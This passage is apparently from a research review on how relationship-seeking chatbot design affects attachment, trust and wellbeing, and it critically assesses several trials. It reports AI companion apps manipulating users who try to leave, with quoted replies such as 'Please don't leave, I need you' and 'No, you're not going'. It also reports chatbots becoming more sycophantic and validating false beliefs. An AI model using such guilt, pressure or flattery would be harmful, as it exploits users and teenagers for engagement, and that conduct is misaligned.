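The study's main limit is that the adolescents read someone else's conversation with a chatbot instead of chatting themselves. Their ratings of a chatbot as "emotionally close" therefore measure how it comes across rather than attachment to it. The styles also differ in many cues at once. The relational chatbot praises the student, uses "I" and promises to be there, while the transparent one gives a disclaimer, writes more formally and refers to research. The student's lines differ too, since the student thanks the chatbot only in the relational transcript. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tone and relational cues are hard to separate, and they suggest testing narrower elements, such as pronouns or particular promises.

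### Setting the dose with a steering vector

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot for a month and varied how relationship-seeking it was, which they define as how strongly a model presents a personality and tries to build a bond with the user. Their definition includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, talking about itself and showing interest in the user.

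The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the chatbot was by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from text, layer by layer, before it replies. They assembled about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and used them to train a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer, and relationship-avoiding replies more likely when subtracted. If the original activations are *A* and the vector is *v*, the steered model continues from *A* + λ*v*, where the multiplier λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. A dose of 0 leaves the model's normal behavior unchanged.

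A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but participants could have undone it by asking the model for a different manner. When simulated users did this, relationship-seeking scores shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale in models with only an instruction, and by less than 0.25 points in strongly steered models. The 297 people who judged the steered conversations found the model more relationship-seeking at higher steering doses, and its replies stayed coherent.

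The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants with a warmer chatbot therefore probably had a more agreeable one. If they became more attached, it could be because the chatbot behaved like a friend or because it told them they were right.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot with memory, which made little difference to most outcomes. Another 1,506 adults had one conversation and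 answered a survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

### Appeal, attachment and demand after a month

The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones on scales from 0 to 100. All the differences are statistically significant except the one for helpfulness.

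| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
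| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.93 |

These figures probably overstate what a company would achieve by removing a persona, because the comparison group talked to a model that the researchers had made colder than normal. Most of the differences are also modest. Six points of extra sadness is a real difference between groups, but it is too small to indicate that someone cannot cope without a chatbot.

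Over the month, the warm chatbots went from being 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session to 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because participants tired of the warm chatbots and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood. The researchers compare this with findings from addiction research that people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

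That comparison may be too strong. Most of the increase in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is ending even if they had come to enjoy it less. After the last session, participants could either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation, but they did not differ reliably on average between the warm and cold chatbots, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

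The result on future demand is harder to dismiss. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial intentions. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. People may not act on their intentions, but this is the pattern one would expect if repeated exposure creates some of the demand that companies say they are meeting.

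The topic of conversation also mattered, sometimes more than the chatbot's manner. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of a warm style, and raised the intention to seek companionship by 7.50 points. A rule about personas would not prevent this, since a plain chatbot can still have regular emotional conversations with users.

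Engagement, attachment and future demand were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience seem to have put people off. A ban on only the most extreme displays could therefore increase attachment, by moving a chatbot from a level that many people dislike towards the one where attachment was highest. However, Kirk and colleagues studied the general public, and people who choose a romantic companion app may well prefer a more relationship-seeking chatbot.

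### Reading the "number needed to harm"

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. They saw signs of dependency in the 23.0% who liked the chatbot less but became sadder about the conversations ending. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern (a "number needed to harm" of 23).

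The number needed to harm of 23 means that for every 23 people, about six would show the pattern with a warm chatbot and five with a cold one, not that one in 23 users becomes dependent. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies rates of roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. Comparing people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one gives a number needed to harm of 11, a difference of about nine percentage points.

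"Harm" overstates this outcome. The classification depends on the direction of two trends, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough. People with a warm chatbot also began with higher ratings, which had more room to fall. Nobody diagnosed these participants with a disorder or checked whether they neglected their friends. The number is a useful warning that averages can hide a less healthy pattern in some users, but multiplying it by the number of chatbot users would not reliably show how many have been harmed.

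### No average effect on wellbeing

After a month of conversations, the chatbot's style had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Participants completed established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

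Kirk and colleagues emphasise that users became more attached without gaining any lasting benefit. The same intervals show that any harm a warmer style did to the average user over four weeks was too small to matter to most people. Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But people who discussed their feelings every day ended up no worse than those who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the difference may reflect a small benefit of discussing politics rather than harm from discussing feelings.

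These results apply to use of 5 or 10 minutes a day. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a companion for three hours a night may also be giving up sleep or time with friends. Participants followed a schedule, so the researchers could not observe whether a warm chatbot makes people use it for longer, which is one of the main ways it might cause harm.

### The trend across 100 models

Ordinary models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released in that period and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model behaved like the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, fairly close to the dose with the greatest effect on attachment.

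The likely reason is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings. First-session ratings reflect the 11-point advantage in engagement, not the 4 points that remain after a month, so training on them would favour more warmth than people want in the long run.

An AI grader scored single replies to prompts that the researchers designed to bring out differences in relationship-seeking. The scores don't show how models behave inside a product with a name, an avatar and months of stored conversations. The list ends in 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued in current models.

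### Comparing a companion with no companion

Other trials compare using a companion chatbot with doing a different activity. They test access to the product rather than its style, so they are more relevant to age gating than to feature bans. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The Replika group reported a greater desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily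 have missed effects that would matter across a whole population.

Participants who wanted more social contact on the first day tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their social lives. In a mediation analysis, perceived humanlikeness statistically accounted for about 57% of the association between wanting contact and reporting an impact. This pattern resembles the causal reasoning behind feature bans.

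This result is weak evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the activity but not how human Replika seemed, so people who saw it as humanlike may have differed in other ways. The link between perceived humanlikeness and reported impact was also just as strong among people who played word games (a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.30 for Replika). Wordle has no persona, so some participants may have rated everything highly. The reported impacts were also benefits, not harms. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, although their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health showed no such link.

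Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether the companion affected vulnerable users more. They grouped participants by mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures, and the more vulnerable group did not report larger social impacts. The companion was not especially habit-forming either. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had continued to use it, while 62% of the word-game group had continued to play. The comparison provides little evidence about people who seek out a companion, because a researcher paid these participants to use Replika.

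Among trials with live conversations, one of those with participants closest in age to adolescents involved nearly 300 first-semester university students. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned them to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a chatbot built to be as supportive as possible, or write one sentence a day in a journal, according to a blog account of the trial, SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. If lonely teenagers respond in the same way, a companion chatbot won't make them lonelier over two weeks, but it may take up time they could better spend texting a classmate.

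Another month-long trial produced different results from Kirk and colleagues' on conversation topics. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different topics and ways of talking to a chatbot for four weeks. They detected no significant effects of either on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Kirk and colleagues asked about milder forms of reliance than dependence or problematic use, such as wishing to discuss a problem with the chatbot between sessions. A month of emotional conversation might increase this milder reliance without causing dependence or problematic use.

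### Humanlike design in different countries

Culture may change how people respond to a persona. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes, then describe what made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether it understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

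These answers support Neugnot-Cerioli's view that conversation itself triggers anthropomorphism. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions, so participants had no such claims to mention. The study therefore probably understates the role of claimed feelings.

Perceived humanlikeness rose with age and then fell, with a peak around the late forties based on the published coefficients. This does not fit well with the idea that younger people are more prone to anthropomorphism, although a curve fitted to a general sample is a poor guide to thirteen-year-olds.

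In a second experiment, the researchers assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of the chatbot. They independently varied presentation features, such as a name, a human icon, informal language and uneven response times, and sociability features, such as warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. On a 5-point scale, the presentation features alone raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.20, the sociability features alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. Removing the presentation features from the most humanlike version would have eliminated only about half of the increase.

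In the trial by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people wrote more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the plainest one (an effect of 0.25 standard deviations) but did not trust it more. The researchers measured trust with a game played after a chat about everyday topics such as food. Participants decided how many points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. The two groups entrusted almost the same number of points, and the trial was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Kim and colleagues did find higher trust in the relational chatbot, but they asked adolescents to rate their trust after a conversation about a personal problem.

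The most humanlike version seemed significantly more human to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians were more likely to see a humanlike chatbot as a friend, whereas Japanese participants were less likely to do so when it had a human presentation without a warm manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who did the work at Google, cite these differences to argue against blanket restrictions. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about individual countries. There is much stronger evidence that the average effect on trust is small than that Brazil and Japan need different rules.

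*CompanionSim* (2026) found that companionship behaviours had no significant overall effect on how humanlike a chatbot seemed to a US sample. Women found chatbots that showed these behaviours less likable, less humanlike and less trustworthy, while men and younger participants showed no significant effect. These results fit Kirk's trial, where people responded worse to the warmest chatbot than to a moderately warm one, but conflict with the idea that any added friendliness increases attachment.

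### Which links these trials establish

The evidence is strongest that a humanlike style makes a chatbot seem more human. This holds on average for adults after a few minutes of conversation, though results vary between countries, and for 11- to 15-year-olds in the United States who read a transcript. The main evidence that style affects attachment is Kirk's four-week trial of UK adults, in which a more relationship-seeking chatbot made people moderately more attached. The trial does not show that they became attached because the chatbot seemed more human. Sycophancy is another plausible explanation, and the mediation result from the Replika trial is too weak to settle the question.

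None of these trials shows that attachment harms people. For the average adult, a month of brief daily conversations with a warmer chatbot neither improved nor worsened wellbeing. Rare harms and harms that take longer than a month to appear remain possible. The longer studies are observational. One of them, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing among Character.AI users followed for about a year. Only 37% of those users completed the second survey, and they were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot more or less.

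Evidence on minors is thinner at every step. Researchers do run live sessions with children, but often to answer other questions. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), for instance, varied whether a parent was present, not how humanlike the chatbot was. The review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) identifies humanlike personas and supportive companionship as features that lead children to see a chatbot as human, but this covers only the first step. None of the trials described here assigned teenagers to warmer or plainer chatbots for several weeks and measured their attachment.

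Ethics explains part of this gap. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon are studying court documents and simulated conversations, partly so that developers can test chatbots without exposing real people to harm. Simulated users can show how a chatbot responds when someone becomes dependent on it, but not whether a real 14-year-old would become dependent. If researchers instead gave a plainer version to teenagers who already use chatbots, Kirk's results suggest that the teenagers would find it less engaging at first, but that much of this difference would disappear within a month.

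## Names, faces, voices and the word "I"

Identity cues are the easiest persona features to write into a rule, because an inspector can open an app and see whether the chatbot has a human name, a portrait or a voice. Inspectors could easily disagree about whether a reply is too warm. The trials of whole conversational styles can't show whether identity cues matter, but a smaller set of experiments changes a name, a voice or the word "I" and keeps the rest of the conversation nearly the same.

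### Why a rule on "I" is easy to write

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used a simple text search to find first-person pronouns but needed other language models to detect the remaining humanlike behaviours. Pronouns were so common that the researchers also plotted their results without them, in case they hid behaviours that might matter more. Excluding pronouns, GPT-4o's most frequent humanlike behaviour was relationship building, followed by references to internal states such as feelings, and a ban on "I" would leave much of both in place.

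Such a ban, which New York legislators proposed and then dropped, would also be easy to get round. A chatbot could say "So sorry about today, always here for you", which contains no first-person pronoun. In Spanish, it could say "te extrañé" ("I missed you"), where the verb ending marks the first person. A text search would also flag the "I" in a cover letter the chatbot drafts, or in words it suggests a teenager say to her friend. A regulator would have to judge whether each "I" refers to the chatbot, and the rule was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

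### Experiments on the pronoun

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of the word "I" on 2,165 US adults. Each participant asked what looked like a language model 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking. The scripted answers were identical except for the opening phrase, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, and others also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

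Using "I" had no detectable effect on how humanlike the system seemed or how trustworthy people found it overall. But when the system used "I", participants rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, and its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The medication result is a possible reason for caution in health products, although it concerns trust in information and provides little evidence about attachment.

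The later paper *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) covers the same two cues in 1,530 US adults and again reports no general effect of "I". The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less humanlike than older generations did and trusted it less. No generation reacted more strongly than the others to either cue. Like the age pattern in the ten-country study, these results count against the idea that younger people are especially susceptible, at least among adults.

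Both papers tested "I" in ordinary answers, where it adds little meaning. "Here's what I found" introduces a search result, and it would mean the same with "the system" in place of "I". The experiments give little reason to ban the pronoun in such answers, but they didn't test the sentences that worry regulators most, such as "I missed you". That sentence claims that the chatbot has feelings, and so would "Jamie missed you" if the chatbot called itself Jamie.

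### A human name and portrait

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, varied a chatbot's name and portrait separately from its emotional language. They told 244 adults aged 21 to 50 that they would be working with an AI chatbot. Half were given a chatbot called "Jamie" with a cartoon silhouette of a person as its profile picture, and the others were given one called "AI-Bot-002" with a picture of a robot. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis. Combining the three features gave eight versions, with about 30 people each.

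Participants labelled 20 images with the chatbot's help. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong. In the conversation that followed, it apologised and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours. The researchers scored how much comfort participants offered in their replies, then asked them how much sympathy they felt and whether they would help the chatbot in future.

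| Outcome | Human name and portrait | Emotional expression | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness (1 to 7) | +0.43 | +1.44 | +0.45 |
| Sympathy and warmth towards the chatbot (1 to 7) | +0.63 | +1.51 | not significant |
| Trying to understand its situation (1 to 5) | +0.24 | +0.62 | not significant |
| Willingness to help it (1 to 5) | not significant | +0.35 | not significant |
| Comfort offered (ratio of typical scores) | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

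The last row is a ratio because the researchers analysed the logarithms of the comfort scores.

Emotional expression raised perceived humanness by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for the name and portrait. Part of that gap comes from the questionnaire, which asked whether the chatbot could experience emotions, so a chatbot that talked about its sadness would score higher almost automatically. The two features also differed in strength. The emotional chatbot called its dusty workplace "quite disgusting", while the portrait showed only the back of a head because the researchers wanted to avoid suggesting a facial expression, gender or ethnicity. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about faces. It also can't separate the effect of the name from that of the portrait, since the two always changed together.

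The experiment lasted about 20 minutes and measured kindness towards a chatbot that had made mistakes, not attachment to it. Someone can feel sorry for Jamie without wanting to talk to it again. The kindness was also limited. The typical comfort score was about 2.9 out of 9 for Jamie and 2.4 for AI-Bot-002, and the researchers counted anything from 1 to 3 as no emotional support. The score reached about 4.4 when the chatbot had all three humanlike features, compared with 1.7 when it had none. The paper's introduction also states that the human identity made people more willing to help, but the direct comparison was not significant (p = 0.158).

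The sympathy result is the most relevant to companion chatbots because sympathy could make it harder to stop using one. Some of the teenagers in the Reddit study felt guilt or obligation towards a chatbot. A human name and portrait raised sympathy by a little over a third of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for such a small change. It is unknown whether the effect would last beyond the first few conversations.

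Dolan (2026) reports in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* that a study by Erik Hermann and colleagues found that humanlike names made people more willing to trust financial advice from AI. But a chatbot can seem more humanlike without people thinking that it has a mind. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the full set of humanlike features, including a name and a human icon, had no significant effect on how conscious, competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed.

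Users also differ in how humanlike they find a chatbot with the same name and avatar. In the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who wanted social contact more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (correlations of 0.34 to 0.45 over the three weeks), but loneliness did not predict perceived humanness (0.03). If those correlations are right, the desire for contact accounts for roughly 12 to 20% of the variation in perceived humanness, while the name and portrait accounted for about 2% in the Jamie experiment. The studies used different questionnaires, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a chatbot with a plain label would still seem humanlike to the people who most want social contact.

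### Voice, and a four-week trial

Voice has a more consistent effect than the pronoun "I". In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people who heard the answers as well as read them rated the system as slightly more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. The published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations in perceived humanness. The 2026 paper reports the same pattern. But these results may not apply to a teenager who talks to a voice every night, which is very different from hearing one read out travel advice for 20 questions.

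Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, tested voice over a longer period. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups. Participants and chatbots exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per participant per day.

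Neither voice had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The trial had about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so a smaller average effect remains possible. A rule against expressive voices would need support from other evidence.

The original version of the paper, which Fang and colleagues released in March 2025, gave a different impression. In that version, voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. The analysis adjusted for how long participants used the chatbot, which they chose themselves after they were assigned voice or text, so the adjustment undid some of the benefit of random assignment.

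Suppose a voice leads lonely people to talk for 30 minutes a day but has no effect on anyone else. Among people who talk for 30 minutes, the voice group would contain more lonely users than the text group, so voice would look harmful even if it had made nobody lonelier. Comparing people with equal hours can also hide harm that a voice causes by keeping people on the app longer. The revised paper's main comparison keeps everyone in their assigned group, and the apparent benefit of voice is no longer significant.

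The correlations with time spent are clearer. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, were also more dependent on it and had more problematic use. But as with the surveys of adolescents, these correlations don't show which came first.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), adds a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and three months of data on about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. It also links heavy use to signs of dependence. Because these people chose how much to use ChatGPT, the added data make the correlation more precise but don't show what caused it.

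Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a chatbot, so the similar results for voice and text could mean that both were harmless or that both caused some harm. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a later French experiment that included a comparison group. Researchers assigned half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

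A trial that large can detect an average change of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the increase in loneliness could be very small. The trial also tested personal conversations with a chatbot rather than any identity cue. If the result holds for teenagers, most of the harm could remain after a chatbot's voice is removed, because teenagers could have the same conversations by text.

### A product name and a character

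ChatGPT, Gemini and Alexa are product names. A character has a personality and often a life story as well as a name. A chatbot that says "I'm Gemini, an AI model made by Google" isn't pretending to be anyone, but one that says "I'm Jamie, and I hated school too" is pretending to be a person with a past. A law that simply prohibited names would cover both, and would force companies to rename ordinary software for little apparent benefit.

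The Jamie experiment falls between these cases. Jamie had a human name but no childhood, friends or history with the participant, so the results can't show how a full character affects people. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting a model as a companion changes the mental capacities people believe it has, which suggests that a chatbot's description matters as well as its name. A company could therefore give a chatbot a neutral name and still lead users to expect a friend by advertising it as one.

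Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier study of reviews of the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. Reviewers who treated the device as a friend or family member were more likely to call it "Alexa" or "she", while others tended to write "Echo" or "it". The name may have encouraged reviewers to feel close to the speaker, or those who already felt close to it may have preferred the name.

Children and teenagers can feel that they are talking to a friend even when a chatbot doesn't play a character. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a UK survey in which ChatGPT was the chatbot that children used most, followed by Gemini and Snapchat's My AI. In the same survey, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. The survey doesn't show which product each child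 had in mind, but the most used products mostly have no life story.

A legal definition could usefully distinguish a name for the software from a name for a person the software is presented as. This distinction is still hard to apply when users choose the name themselves, as Replika allows, or write the whole character, as many do on Character.AI.

### Testing a name with adolescents

All the experiments above on pronouns, names and voices involved adults. The 11- to 15-year-olds compared two transcripts that differed in much more than the word "I", so their responses can't isolate the pronoun's effect. Surveys can't isolate the effect of a feature either. L. Monique Ward and colleagues surveyed 487 adolescents aged 13 to 19 and found no age differences in their tendency to anthropomorphise, but they did not vary any feature of a chatbot. A lawmaker who bans human names for minors is therefore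 relying on evidence of modest short-term effects in adults.

To separate the effect of a human name from that of a life story, researchers could recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who already use a chatbot and randomly assign them to one of three versions of the same model. The first would have a plain label such as "AI assistant", the second a human name and nothing else, and the third the same name with a life story. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the name, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the life story. Researchers should draw the name at random from a long list, because teenagers might react to a particular name, such as "Jamie", rather than to human names in general.

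A language model that has been told it is Jamie may write more warmly, and the researchers would then be testing the effect of that warmth as well as the name. They could avoid this by showing the name only on the screen and giving the model identical instructions in the first two versions. They would also need to record whether teenagers in the plain group named the chatbot themselves.

The test should last at least a month and measure closeness, distress when access ends, time spent and contact with friends. It would need about 5,700 teenagers, or 1,900 in each group, to reliably detect the small effect a name is likely to have. If a name raises perceived humanness by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the Jamie experiment, and each standard deviation of humanness raises attachment by an assumed 0.3, the expected effect on attachment is 0.09 standard deviations. A chatbot company could easily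 reach that many teenagers, and could limit the ethical risk by offering the plainer versions only to those who already use a named character.

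## Expressed emotion, claimed feelings and reminders that the chatbot is a machine

What a chatbot writes about feelings seems to matter more than its name. In the Jamie experiment by Li and colleagues, emotional language raised perceived humanness about three times as much as a human name and portrait did. But "emotional language" covers several kinds of sentence that rules for chatbots often merge. Four are worth separating:

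- Warmth towards the user: "That sounds like a miserable afternoon."
- Flattery: "You did nothing wrong, and she owes you an apology."
- A claim to have feelings: "I was lonely while you were at school."
- An emotional appeal to stay: "Please don't go yet, I need you."

The warm sentence is about the user's afternoon and makes no claim about the chatbot. A chatbot can flatter a user without having a persona, and it can claim to have feelings without asking the user for anything. An appeal to stay is made when the user is trying to leave, and it can work without any claimed feelings, for example when the chatbot hints at a secret.

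Developers may find the four harder to separate than lawmakers do. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to give incorrect information and to validate users' mistaken beliefs. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used had a similar side effect. A company that tries to make its chatbot warmer may therefore also make it more flattering.

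### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Most of what is known about emotional appeals comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure in their earlier experiment was 11.8%. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the most engaged ones, so an app that responds to goodbyes reaches its keenest users most often.

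The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular companion apps. The users were simulated, despite the phrase "real farewells" in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o wrote four friendly messages as the user, then the researchers sent a prepared goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, with very high agreement.

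The researchers coded 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The paper's closing discussion gives the share as "nearly half", which its counts do not support.

"Manipulative" covers a wide range of replies here. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Replies implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, or that the user needed its permission to leave, are more troubling. These made up at most 129 of the five apps' 1,000 replies to goodbyes.

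The audit does not show why the apps reply like this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may resist a goodbye because the role calls for it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned. A companion app can let users leave without resisting, as Flourish does.

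### How long people stay, and why

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Part of Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time after the reply | Average messages after the reply |
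|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Harm from abandonment | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
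| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |

The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies, and the experiment did not include it. The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have been counted under more than one tactic.

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is so large because hardly anyone answers a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, that reply added three or four messages and about 80 seconds. Some of the increase came from the reply's wording, since participants had to write back to find out what Jessie wanted to say. They also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and may have had less reason to leave than a teenager with homework to finish.

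Of the five replies, "I need you" most resembles a claim to have feelings. It had the smallest effect, though the effect of "You're leaving already?" was only slightly larger. A ban on claimed feelings that was meant to reduce time spent on the app would miss the most effective tactic.

Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Anger statistically accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not for extra time, which suggests that people wrote a quick retort and left. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity accounted for part of the longer stay after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. But fifteen minutes is too short to build much of a bond, and some teenagers in the Reddit study described feeling guilty towards a chatbot.

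A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, gives clearer evidence about enjoyment. It compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral goodbye after five or 15 minutes of chat. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment unchanged at about 57. People stayed without expecting to enjoy themselves more or less, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the reply trapped them. The length of the earlier conversation made no difference.

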